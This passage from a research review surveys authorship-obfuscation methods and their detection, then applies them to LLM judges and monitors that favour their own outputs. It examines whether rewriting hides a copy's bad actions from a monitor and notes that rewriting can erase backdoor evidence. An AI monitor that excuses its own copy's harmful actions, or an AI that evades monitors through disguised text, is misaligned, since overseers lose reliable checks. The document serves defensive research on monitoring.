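The replication is also smaller than it looks, because the 1,000 random lists of candidates that Wang and colleagues drew for each test reuse the same few dozen people. They report that every difference is highly significant, but an accuracy of 36.6% across 21 writers corresponds to about eight correctly attributed essays, and 14.0% across 27 writers to about four. The direction of the differences is believable because it agrees with the original study. Their exact sizes, and especially the order of imitation and translation, could easily change with another group of writers.

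Writers can also disguise their style by having someone else rewrite their text. Wang's survey describes a 2014 experiment in which Mechanical Turk workers rewrote other people's Yelp reviews. With 40 candidates, attribution accuracy fell from 95% to 55%, still 22 times the rate of guessing. The workers mostly changed individual sentences and kept the content in the same order. The researchers also had nearly 15,000 words of known writing per reviewer, about twice as much as in the 2012 study, which probably made the reviewers easier to identify.

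### Automatic disguise

PAN is a series of shared tasks in which teams test text-forensics software on common data. From 2016 to 2018 it included obfuscation tasks, in which entrants tried to defeat verification programs that other teams had submitted in earlier years. One 2016 entry, style neutralization, measured features such as sentence length and punctuation and changed each text to bring them closer to the average, for example by splitting long sentences. A 2017 entry, document simplification, swapped contractions for full forms or the reverse, removed some remarks in parentheses and replaced words with synonyms. Another team translated texts through German and French.

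These programs change text without testing which changes affect the classifier. Mutant-X, from 2019, searches for those changes. It produces many variants of a document by replacing words with similar ones, and scores each variant on how confident an internal classifier is about the true author and how close the text remains to the original. It keeps the best variants, changes them further and repeats the process.

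This approach can fail if an investigator uses a different classifier. Haroon, Zaffar and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation*, using groups of five authors. When Mutant-X disguised documents to fool a support vector machine, that classifier misattributed 93.7% of them, but a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, misattributed only 1.6%. The support vector machine relied heavily on words such as "by" and "and", while the random forest gave more weight to features such as the frequency of the letter "a".

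Haroon and colleagues therefore used an ensemble of ten small classifiers, each trained on 30 randomly chosen features, as Mutant-X's internal classifier. A disguise has to change many aspects of the text at once to fool the ensemble. With this change, 11 classifiers that an investigator might use misattributed an average of 38.0% of documents, compared with 18.3% when the internal classifier was a support vector machine and 21.7% when it was a random forest.

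This is a real improvement, but the investigator would still name the right author about 62% of the time. The text also lost some meaning. The average METEOR score, which measures how closely the wording matches the original on a scale from 0 to 1, fell to 0.36 from 0.40 and 0.42. METEOR allows for some synonyms but still penalizes many good paraphrases, so low scores are partly to be expected from a thorough disguise.

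### StyleRemix and rewriting by language models

Language models can rewrite whole sentences more fluently than these programs. *StyleRemix* (Fisher, Hallinan and colleagues, 2024) finds what is unusual about an author's writing by measuring it on seven scales, including length, formality, sarcasm and the use of function words, and comparing the results with the average for a group of authors. It then rewrites the text using a small Llama 3 model with add-on modules, each of which shifts the style in one direction. If the author is far more formal than average, for example, it shifts the text strongly toward informality.

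The researchers tested it on writing by 14 authors in four genres, with a separate classifier for each genre. The classifiers averaged 94.0% accuracy before any disguise. The main measure is the drop rate, the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

drop rate = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before.

Drop rates from tests with different numbers of authors are hard to compare because chance accuracy depends on the number of authors. If accuracy falls from 94% to 55%, the drop rate is (94 − 55) / 94 = 41%, which is close to StyleRemix's result on presidential speeches. That test had only three speakers (George W. Bush, Barack Obama and Donald Trump), so guessing would be right 33% of the time and give a drop rate of 65%. The disguise therefore moved accuracy about two thirds of the way to chance.

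| Method | Speeches | Novels | Scholarly essays | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleRemix, best version for each genre | 41.2% | 35.6% | 11.5% | 42.0% |
| JAMDEC, which rebuilds a text from its keywords | 29.2% | 24.9% | 6.1% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, told to rewrite the text | 16.8% | 11.3% | 2.5% | 18.9% |
| Style neutralization, from PAN 2016 | 15.1% | 13.5% | 4.6% | 12.1% |
| Translation through German and French | 10.3% | 7.0% | 1.5% | 9.4% |

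Simply asking a model to rewrite a text hid its author rather poorly, and a larger model was no better. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters had a drop rate of 17.6% on speeches, slightly above the 70-billion version. StyleRemix used the smaller model and hid authors better, which suggests that choosing what to change matters more than fluency. JAMDEC hid authors better than StyleRemix on blogs but kept much less of the meaning. Its rewrites scored 45 out of 100 for similarity to the original, against 74 for StyleRemix.

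Translation had almost no effect on the scholarly essays, which come from the collection that Brennan and colleagues assembled, but in the replication, translation through German cut accuracy with ten candidates by more than a quarter. The classifiers probably explain much of the difference. Fisher and colleagues used a fine-tuned neural network that could learn each author's subjects, which translation doesn't change. The essays in the replication were all about neighborhoods, so the classifier had to depend more on style. If so, the low drop rates on the scholarly essays reflect surviving topic more than surviving style.

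More recent demonstrations can show that a disguise works on a particular text, but they are too small to give error rates. In *StegoStylo* (2026), which uses steganography (hiding material inside a text), a verification program rated the true author of one disguised text as the least likely of all the candidates. *Occluded Oculus* (2026) applies combinations of disguises to a single manifesto.

### Detecting the disguise

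A disguise can also fail by being obvious. Mutant-X's synonyms sometimes made its changes easy to notice, as when it turned "the first print run" into "the ane print run".

Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2020), in *A Girl Has A Name*, used language models to look for this kind of awkwardness. Their detector calculates how likely each word is in its context, summarizes the pattern over the whole document, and passes the summary to a classifier. Automatic disguises tend to introduce unlikely words, so the pattern differs from that of ordinary writing. They tested versions of the detector against Mutant-X and the two rule-based PAN programs, using formal essays and blog posts. The best detectors had an average F1 of 0.87, with 0.92 on the essays and 0.77 on the blogs. Scores were slightly higher when the detectors only had to find disguises that had fooled an attribution classifier.

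The average somewhat overstates the detector's performance, because Mahmood and colleagues tried 160 versions and reported the best for each set of texts, assuming a determined investigator would do the same. Half of the versions had an average F1 of 0.72 or less. The average error rate also varied greatly by disguise, from 7% for document simplification to 48% for style neutralization and 72% for Mutant-X. Most detectors therefore had trouble with Mutant-X, the most sophisticated program, despite its occasional mistakes.

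The rarity of disguised writing would also be a problem in practice. The best detector for blogs found 71% of the disguised posts, and 85% of the posts it flagged were disguised. The test contained 1,900 original posts and 277 disguised ones, so the detector must have flagged about 35 originals, or 1.8%. If only one post in 1,000 were disguised, a detector with the same rates would flag about 26 innocent posts for every disguised one it caught. It would therefore be more useful for checking a single suspicious letter than for searching the internet.

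A detector also has to match the disguise technique. In *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings*, Gröndahl and Asokan (2019) argued that different techniques leave different traces and that a general detector would be hard to build. They also found no automatic method that reliably hid the author while keeping the meaning. StyleRemix produces smoother text than the programs Mahmood and colleagues tested, so the 0.87 may not apply to it.

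### Classifiers that expect a disguise

Knowing that a text is disguised gives an investigator reason to prepare differently, though it does not identify the author. In *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation*, Zhai, Rusert and colleagues (2022) ran posts known to be by 15 bloggers through two disguise programs and trained classifiers on the results. Each classifier had 80 posts per blogger for training and 20 for testing. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

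| Training posts | Tested on originals | Tested on simplified posts | Tested on Mutant-X posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 76.7% | 50.7% | 44.3% |
| Simplified | 57.3% | 68.6% | 57.3% |
| Mutant-X | 72.0% | 48.5% | 75.7% |
| Both disguises | 68.3% | 63.9% | 69.0% |
| Both disguises and originals | 66.3% | 61.2% | 68.8% |

When the investigator knew which program the author had used, Mutant-X offered almost no protection. Attribution accuracy returned to 75.7%, one percentage point below the original level. Document simplification protected authors better, perhaps because it makes more and larger changes. Mutant-X was therefore the easiest disguise to undo. Mahmood and colleagues had found it the hardest to detect, but the two studies used different versions of the program.

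Guessing the wrong program lowered accuracy. A classifier trained on Mutant-X posts scored 48.5% on simplified posts, no better than one trained only on undisguised posts. Zhai and colleagues say that training on disguised text always tends to help, which is true on average but not in this case. An investigator who is unsure can train on both disguises and on originals, which recovers much of the lost accuracy but lowers accuracy on undisguised posts by about ten points.

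This recovery requires samples of each candidate's known writing and a copy of the disguise program. Both are easy to obtain when the program is public and always works the same way. Wang's survey also points out that people can reverse disguises that involve little randomness. A person who improvises a new style is harder to prepare for, because the investigator can't apply that person's disguise to the candidates' old essays. None of these studies trained a classifier on manual disguises, so the apparent advantage of manual disguises over software is partly untested.

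The rows of the table below differ in the number of candidate authors, the kind of text and the classifier, so comparisons across a row are safer than comparisons down a column. The StyleRemix and Llama figures are estimates from the drop rates and the 94% average accuracy. An adapted classifier is one trained on text disguised by the same method.

| Method | Candidates | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Against an adapted classifier |
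|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation by the author | 10 | 36.6% | 14.0% | Not measured |
| Imitation of McCarthy | 10 | 36.6% | 21.5% | Not measured |
| Translation through Japanese | 10 | 36.6% | 23.6% | Not measured |
| Rewriting by other people | 40 | 95% | 55% | Not measured |
| Document simplification | 15 | 76.7% | 50.7% | 68.6% |
| Mutant-X | 15 | 76.7% | 44.3% | 75.7% |
| Mutant-X guided by a committee of classifiers | 5 | Not reported | About 62% | Not measured |
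| StyleRemix, speeches | 3 | About 94% | About 55% | Not measured |
| Llama 3 70B told to rewrite, speeches | 3 | About 94% | About 78% | Not measured |

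## Trials of rewriting text to hide its author from a model judge

If a judge favors its own answers because it recognizes their style, changing the style should make it fairer. When Mahbub and Feng tested this, replacing two words with synonyms made judges somewhat less likely to pick their own wrong answers, but a much more thorough rewrite made them more likely to. Their explanation is that a judge also favors answers it agrees with, and rewording does not hide that agreement.

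### Answers with one right option

Five models acted as both authors and judges: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. They answered 2,086 multiple-choice questions about stories and magazine articles averaging 4,200 words. Each answer consisted of one of four options and a short reason. A judge then received the passage, the question and two answers, one of them its own, and had to choose the correct one.

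The researchers kept only pairs in which exactly one option was right. They asked the judge about each pair twice, with the order swapped, and dropped any verdict that changed. Every remaining verdict was clearly right or wrong, but this filtering leaves out the cases where the judge was unsure.

Larger models were generally better judges, but not when their own answers were wrong. DeepSeek-V3 chose its own answer in 73% of comparisons, although that answer was right in only 66%. When its own answer was wrong, the model judged less accurately than either Llama 4 model.

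In a separate conversation, the researchers asked each judge which answer it had written. In about 6,700 comparisons where the judge's own answer was wrong, claiming that answer and preferring it had a correlation of 0.63. If judges had claimed their own answer half the time and preferred it half the time, the two replies would have matched in about 82% of comparisons. The correlation is consistent with recognition causing self-preference, but it could also arise if judges claim whichever answer they prefer, so changing the text is a better test of whether recognition is the cause.

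### Replacing two words

Llama 3.3 70B, a model outside the group, picked two words in the judge's own answer and supplied synonyms, avoiding very common words and words from the question. The idea came from software that detects machine-written text by relying on how a small edit tends to change a text's perplexity most for the model that wrote it.

Recognition fell overall, mostly in the stronger models, and judges became more accurate in the cases where their own answer was wrong. Mahbub and Feng give exact figures for four additional judges:

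| Judge | Accuracy when its own answer was wrong | Recognition of its own answers, all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.78% → 33.52% | 8.28% → 7.11% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.84% → 32.18% | 66.99% → 65.89% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 28.28% → 31.43% | 76.23% → 72.94% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.56% → 63.94% | 46.17% → 42.84% |

The gains are small, and three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. The changes in the two columns are also only loosely related. Mistral's accuracy rose the most, yet it hardly ever recognized its own answers to begin with, and its recognition score fell by only 1.2 percentage points. The columns cover different sets of comparisons, so their changes need not match exactly, but Mistral's result suggests that the synonyms did more than make judges less able to identify their own answers.

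### Checking for lost quality

An answer with two awkward synonyms might lose simply because it is worse. To check this, the researchers showed the same altered pairs to judges that had written neither answer. If the synonyms had damaged the answer, these judges' votes for it should have fallen about as much as its author's did. In an invented example, if the author's votes fell by 6 points and the other judges' votes by 1 point, lost quality would explain about 1 point of the author's drop, and the other 5 would be specific to the author.

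Every judge reacted considerably more when the altered answer was its own. OpenAI's o3 also found little difference in quality between the original and altered answers, and 30 paid annotators showed no detectable preference in 2,500 comparisons.

This is a good control for quality, but it cannot separate recognition from familiarity. Replacing a word with a synonym makes a text less predictable mainly for the model that chose the original word. A judge that gives higher scores to predictable text would therefore also react most to changes in its own answer, even without recognizing the answer as its own.

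Rewriting to hide authorship should also leave the judge's correct verdicts unchanged. Across all comparisons, including those where the judge's own answer was right, replacing words with synonyms raised accuracy for six of nine judges, by as much as 5.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B. It lowered accuracy for the other three, including DeepSeek-V3, which lost 2.8 points. DeepSeek-V3's own answer was right in 66% of comparisons. If its accuracy rose by, say, 5 points in the other 34%, it must have fallen by about 7 points where its answer was right. Accuracy rose by an average of only 0.8 points across the nine judges, so the method mainly replaces errors in favor of the judge's own answer with errors against it.

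The researchers also tried replacing four words, adding spelling mistakes and using an obfuscation program called Tarot. They suggest ranking such methods by how much more they change the verdicts of the model that wrote the text than those of a judge that didn't. This standard is sensible because a method that works by damaging the text would score badly.

### Restyling code

In a second test, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B each compared their own failing Python programs with working ones by six other models. Qwen3-Coder, which had written none of the programs, rewrote code in a different idiom but left the comments unchanged. The researchers discarded the 2% of rewrites that changed a program's output on the test cases.

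| Author of the working program | Accuracy of Llama 3.1 | Accuracy of Llama 3.3 | Llama 3.3's recognition of its own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 18% → 18% | 14% → 36% | 36% → 31% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26% → 35% | 23% → 55% | 14% → 14% |
| GPT-4o | 37% → 37% | 39% → 50% | 7% → 4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33% → 43% | 67% → 83% | 0% → 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 22% → 22% | 38% → 50% | 13% → 13% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 14% → 22% | 13% → 13% | 33% → 20% |

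Accuracy rose in eight of the twelve pairings and fell in none. Mahbub and Feng attribute this to reduced recognition, but the results for Llama 3.3 don't support that explanation well. Its accuracy rose most against GPT-3.5, even though its recognition didn't drop in that pairing. Recognition dropped most against Phi, but accuracy didn't improve. The samples are too small for much confidence either way. The figures of 67% and 83%, for example, probably represent four and five programs out of six.

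Another possibility is that restyling made some bugs easier to see. Asking judges that had written neither program would test this, but the researchers report using such judges only for the reading questions. The rewrites also kept the comments, which were the strongest cue when Bisztray and colleagues trained classifiers to attribute code, so changing the comments too might have a larger effect.

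### When the judge rewrites its rival's answer

Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers would sound like the judge. Swapping two words for synonyms had reduced recognition a little, and they expected removing every difference in style to reduce it much more. Recognition rose instead, and judges became more likely to choose their own wrong answers.

A judge can still prefer its own answer when both answers are in the same style, an effect attributed to "shared belief". Suppose the judge chose option B when it first answered a question and its rival chose C, which is correct. B will probably still look right to the judge when it rereads the passage. If both answers are in the judge's style, the main remaining difference is the choice between B and C, so the judge prefers B. It also picks B when asked which answer it wrote, because B is what it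 would have said. A judge that can't recognize style could therefore get a perfect recognition score by answering the question again.

This explains well why self-preference would survive the rewrite, but less easily why it would rise above its original level. If the judge's own style had been helping its answer, giving the rival the same style should have removed that advantage. For the preference to rise, either the rival's original wording must have been helping it or the paraphrase must have weakened its case. Weakening is plausible, because the judge was restating an argument for an option it thought was wrong. The check with outside judges would have shown whether the paraphrases were less convincing, but the researchers don't report that check for these paraphrases.

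Other data support a distinction between style and belief. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, chose between human and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. The descriptions of each item drew on the same facts, so a model's own text differed from the others in style but hardly in belief. After adjusting for the models' shared preference for each author's text, models favored their own text by a further 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The analysis would almost certainly have detected an effect of 5 points.

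Żatuchin applied the same analysis to an experiment in which four models answered questions using two background passages, one retrieved and one written by a model. When a model writes its own background passage, it restates what it already believes. The models' extra preference for their own text was 14.8 points in this experiment, although they also favored passages by other models in their family. Shared belief would explain this contrast, but the two experiments differ in other ways and neither includes a model newer than 2024.

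A judge that agrees with a wrong answer would agree with it whoever wrote it, so hiding the author would not remove a preference that comes from shared belief. A judge also needs beliefs about what is correct to be useful. Mahbub and Feng therefore suggest trying to keep judges from relying too heavily on their first opinion, rather than trying to eliminate self-preference.

### Setting style against belief

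To compare the two influences, the researchers had the judge write a reason for its rival's correct option and the rival write one for the judge's wrong option. The judge then had to choose between its own option and the one supported by a reason in its own style.

The three larger judges became more likely to choose the correct option when they had written the reason for it. The two smaller ones became more likely to keep their wrong option when the rival had written the reason for it. Mahbub and Feng conclude that stronger models recognize their own style and sometimes favor it over their original choice.

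The quality of the reasons could explain both results. A large model probably writes better reasons than most of its rivals, and a small model probably writes worse ones, so judges that followed the better argument would behave the same way. The researchers report informally that the larger judges still switched when the rivals were also strong models, but less often. A reason for the correct option may also be easier to write well, since the passage supports it.

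Belief also mattered. Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, both larger judges, kept their original option more than half the time when it was correct and a weaker model had written the reason for it. Style and belief therefore both seem to influence strong judges, but the experiment can't show which matters more.

### Rewriting by a third model

The reversal might not occur if another model did the rewriting. The judge's paraphrase put the rival's answer into wording familiar to the judge and left the judge's own answer untouched. A third model could rewrite both answers the same way, so that neither had the judge's wording. It would also have no reason to favor either answer, unless it had its own view of the question.

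Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, ran a test close to this one. They used open-ended requests, which have no single correct answer, and took the combined verdict of other strong models as the standard. Their measure is

bias = share of comparisons the judge awards to its own answers − share the other models award to those answers.

They then had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style, either "attractive" or "humorous". They left DeepSeek out of the reference panel for this test.

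| Judge | Style | Bias before | Bias after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base version | Attractive | 18.7 points | 7.2 points | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base version | Attractive | 3.3 points | 1.4 points | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Humorous | 8.4 points | 5.9 points | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Humorous | 2.0 points | 1.2 points | 40% |

Bias fell in all four cases, which suggests that rewriting by a third model doesn't necessarily increase bias. But the two large judges had little bias to remove. Each comparison used 500 requests, so the drop for Qwen2.5 72B is about four verdicts. The change for Llama 3.1 8B is much more convincing, though few people would choose a small base model as a judge.

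To check that the rewrites kept the meaning, the researchers compared embeddings of the answers before and after rewriting. This comparison can show that the topic and general content stayed the same, but it could easily miss a changed number or a missing warning. Rewriting may also have reduced real differences in quality between the answers.

The studies also use different tasks. Shared belief has less room to influence a judge's choice between two acceptable replies to an open-ended request than between a right and a wrong option. In a direct comparison, a third model would paraphrase both answers to the reading questions.

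### Losing evidence along with style

In forensic work, an author disguises a text to escape an investigator. Here the overseer rewrites the text, and the monitor that might recognize it is a copy of its author. Some weaknesses of human disguises therefore matter less. It doesn't matter if the monitor can detect that a program rewrote a text, as long as the program rewrites every text. If it rewrote only those by the monitor's copy, signs of rewriting would reveal the author.

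The rewriting model also adds its own stylistic habits to the text. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports that Mistral 7B rewrote machine-written text in three rounds to make it sound more human. A detector still identified 95% of the texts as machine-written, and their choice of verbs moved further from the human average. Ardoin and colleagues found that their detector became less accurate when they paraphrased human text as well as model text, because the paraphrased human text resembled the model's. If a closely related model did the rewriting, a monitor might likewise mistake all the text for its own and judge it leniently.

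Lost meaning is a more serious problem for an overseer than for an anonymous author. A person hiding their identity can accept a clumsy sentence or a missing detail, but the sign of a harmful action may be a single unusual web address or command option, which a rewriter could omit, make less unusual or even correct. In the three-round test with Mistral, only 13.1% of the events in the original texts remained. That is an extreme case with a small model, but it shows that a rewrite can be fluent and still lose most of the original content.

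The earlier calculation of missed actions gives an idea of how much loss is tolerable. In that example, a monitor that recognized 20% of its copy's bad actions missed 16% of them, and one that recognized none missed 10%. Suppose that a rewriter hides the author perfectly but erases the evidence in a share *e* of bad actions. The monitor then misses

*e* + (1 − *e*) × 10%,

which is more than 16% once *e* passes 6.7%. So a rewriter that spoiled more than one bad action in 15 would do more harm than good, even with a perfect disguise.

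For code, the overseer can run tests before and after rewriting, as Mahbub and Feng did. But tests mostly cover what a program is supposed to do, and a backdoor might respond only to a secret input that no test includes. A rewrite could therefore remove the backdoor from the monitor's copy and still pass every test. The company would then approve the original program with the backdoor in it.

### Judges that learn the disguise

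A judge might also learn to identify the author despite the rewriting. In the forensic experiments with Mutant-X, a classifier trained on disguised text could recover nearly all of its lost accuracy. For *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2024) had three small language models paraphrase Reddit comments and model-written replies, then trained Mistral 7B to reconstruct the original from the paraphrase.

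One measure of success was BLEU, which counts overlapping runs of words and is 1 for an exact match. Another was a neural network's rating of how similar the style was to the original's.

| Text compared with the original | BLEU, model-written | Style similarity, model-written | BLEU, human-written | Style similarity, human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
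| One reconstruction | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Best of 100 reconstructions | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

The method recovered much more of the wording of model-written text than of human text. Paraphrasing also hid less when a model had written the original. Those paraphrases had a style similarity of 0.80 before reconstruction, probably because the paraphrasers write like other models. The last row overstates what a judge could do, because choosing the best of 100 reconstructions requires the original text.

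Reconstruction helped detectors that only had to distinguish machine-written from human text. The researchers reconstructed only the texts that a classifier labelled as paraphrases. Across seven detectors and three collections, the published AUROC scores average 0.70 before reconstruction and 0.82 after it.

The method also partly worked on paraphrases by GPT-4, which the reconstruction model had not seen in training. A single reconstruction raised BLEU from 0.21 to 0.26. Switching between rewriters would therefore make the disguise harder to learn, but a trained judge might still identify the author.

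An untrained judge seems unlikely to be able to undo paraphrasing. When Rivera Soto and colleagues merely asked the three paraphrasing models to undo their own paraphrases of human text, the best of 100 attempts had a BLEU of 0.08 to 0.11, compared with 0.08 for the paraphrases. Those models were small, and a stronger one might do better.

However, a judge may not need the original words to recognize a text's author. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) describes a detector that compares how the unpredictability of words rises and falls through a text with the patterns in reference texts. Its AUROC fell by less than one point out of 100 when a program paraphrased the test texts. This detector also only separates human from machine text, but its result shows that some statistical patterns survive mild paraphrasing.

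Developers could accidentally teach a judge to recognize its own answers after they have been rewritten, for instance by training it on rewritten answers and rewarding verdicts that happen to favor its own. They can reduce this risk by using different rewriters for training and monitoring, and by retesting recognition after each round of training.

### Comparing the disguises

Researchers have tested only some rewriting methods on model judges. The figures below for translation and summary come instead from *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, which used classifiers trained on examples that an ordinary judge would not have.

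| Change to the text | What it removes | Measured effect | Cost to the judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synonyms in the judge's own answer | Two of the author's word choices | 3 to 7 points more accurate on its own wrong answers, in four judges | Overall accuracy changed by −2.8 to +5.4 points |
| Restyling code | Idiom and structure, but not comments | More accurate on its own failing programs in 8 of 12 pairings | Not measured on working programs |
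| Paraphrase of the rival's answer by the judge | Most differences in style between the two | More self-preference | Less accurate on its own wrong answers |
| Rewriting of both answers by a third model | Most of each author's wording and tone | Bias 30% to 61% lower, in four judges | Not measured directly |
| Plain formatting for every answer | Headings, lists and bold type | Not measured for self-preference | Not measured, probably small for prose |
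| Translation | Original words and some grammar | Not measured on judges; a retrained classifier still scored 92% | Not measured |
| One-paragraph summary | Wording, layout, length and much detail | Not measured on judges; a retrained classifier scored 58% | Not measured, probably the largest |

Removing markdown formatting is worth trying even if it doesn't reduce self-recognition. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and lists. On 30 of these pairs, four of the judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average. Removing the formatting would therefore stop judges from rewarding models, including themselves, for heavy formatting. It could do harm where layout carries meaning, as in tables and indented code.

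Summarizing hides the author more thoroughly than the other methods in the table, and it might also reduce bias by shortening the text. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference grew with output length on code and medical conversations, possibly because longer outputs are harder to check. But when a monitor reads a summary of an agent's actions, the summarizer decides what the monitor sees, so a summary is a poor choice unless the monitor can also consult the original.

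### Changing the judge instead

The alternative is to leave the text alone and change how the judge responds to it. The easiest way is to instruct the judge, but this doesn't seem to work. Ansari and colleagues told their eight judges not to infer which model had written each medical answer, and all of them still favored their own answers.

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried steering a judge by adding patterns to its activations. Their judge, Llama 3.1 8B, compared its own news summaries with those of GPT-3.5, and three other models supplied the reference verdicts. The researchers built some patterns by averaging the difference in activations between biased and unbiased verdicts, and others by searching for a pattern that made the unbiased verdict more likely. They did this both with and without telling the judge which summary was its own. For comparison,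 they warned the judge about self-preference in the prompt and fine-tuned it on pairs of better and worse verdicts.

The table shows how often each method reversed a verdict. A good method has a high figure in the first column and low figures in the other two.

| Method | Wrong votes for itself | Correct votes for itself | Correct votes for the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | 0% | 100% | 88% |
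| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Averaged pattern, authors shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Averaged pattern, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Searched pattern, authors shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Searched pattern, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |

The 97% figure is not impressive when read with the other columns. A judge that always voted for its rival would score 100%, 100% and 0%, and the averaged patterns come close to that. They seem to have made the judge vote against itself more than they made it fair. With equal numbers of the three kinds of verdict, the best steering method would have corrected 97 errors and introduced 97. Fine-tuning would have corrected 49 and introduced 19, though it may have benefited from training on the same kinds of examples. The result for the prompt warning is so perverse that it may be a mistake in the table.

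Every steering pattern in this study reversed at least 47% of the judge's correct votes for itself, and one reversed 93%. Mahbub and Feng mistakenly cite these figures, which come from two different patterns, as an increase caused by steering, but the results still support their broader point.

A change in the form of the question did less damage. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, first measured the bias of 20 judges. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer, and the researchers kept pairs whose scores were within 0.25 points on a 10-point scale. They defined a judge's bias as

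bias = rate of choosing its own answer − rate of choosing a given answer when neither is its own,

and they counted a choice only if the judge made it in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of these pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4%, for a bias of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −22.9 points. Eight judges favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. Hiding the author from a judge that marks itself down could raise its scores for its own work, so a disguise will not always make a judge stricter.

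To reduce the bias, Yang and colleagues had the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This was meant to reduce the influence of any one familiar feature of the text on the verdict. Across four judges that strongly preferred their own answers, the bias fell by an average of 31.5%. Much of that average comes from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The other three must have averaged between 10% and 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure. The judges remained about as good at spotting clearly better answers. Asking them to explain their reasoning before the verdict did not reliably reduce the bias.

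Developers can also train judges to agree more with each other. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same conversations. The resulting models had biases of 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 points for the developers' own chat versions. *Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling* (2026) reports that training a group of judges on one another's verdicts, without human labels, reduced bias. The judges also performed better, even when weaker models led the polling. Both methods could make judges more alike, which would weaken a mixed panel if they also came to share more mistakes.

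### Using a rewrite without relying on it

For a monitor, a fresh context or a second strong model is a better first choice than rewriting, because each leaves the evidence intact. Splitting the verdict into separate questions is also easy to try. Rewriting makes more sense as an additional check. One instance of the monitor could review the original action while another reviewed a version reworded by a different model, and the system could block the action if either flagged it. The original would still contain any fault that the rewriter had erased, and the second instance might catch a fault that the first had excused because the wording was familiar.

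None of these trials tested that arrangement, or any rewriting of a monitor's own actions. The arrangement would also raise more false alarms. If each reading wrongly flagged 2% of harmless actions, the two together would flag between 2% and 4%, depending on how often both flagged the same action.
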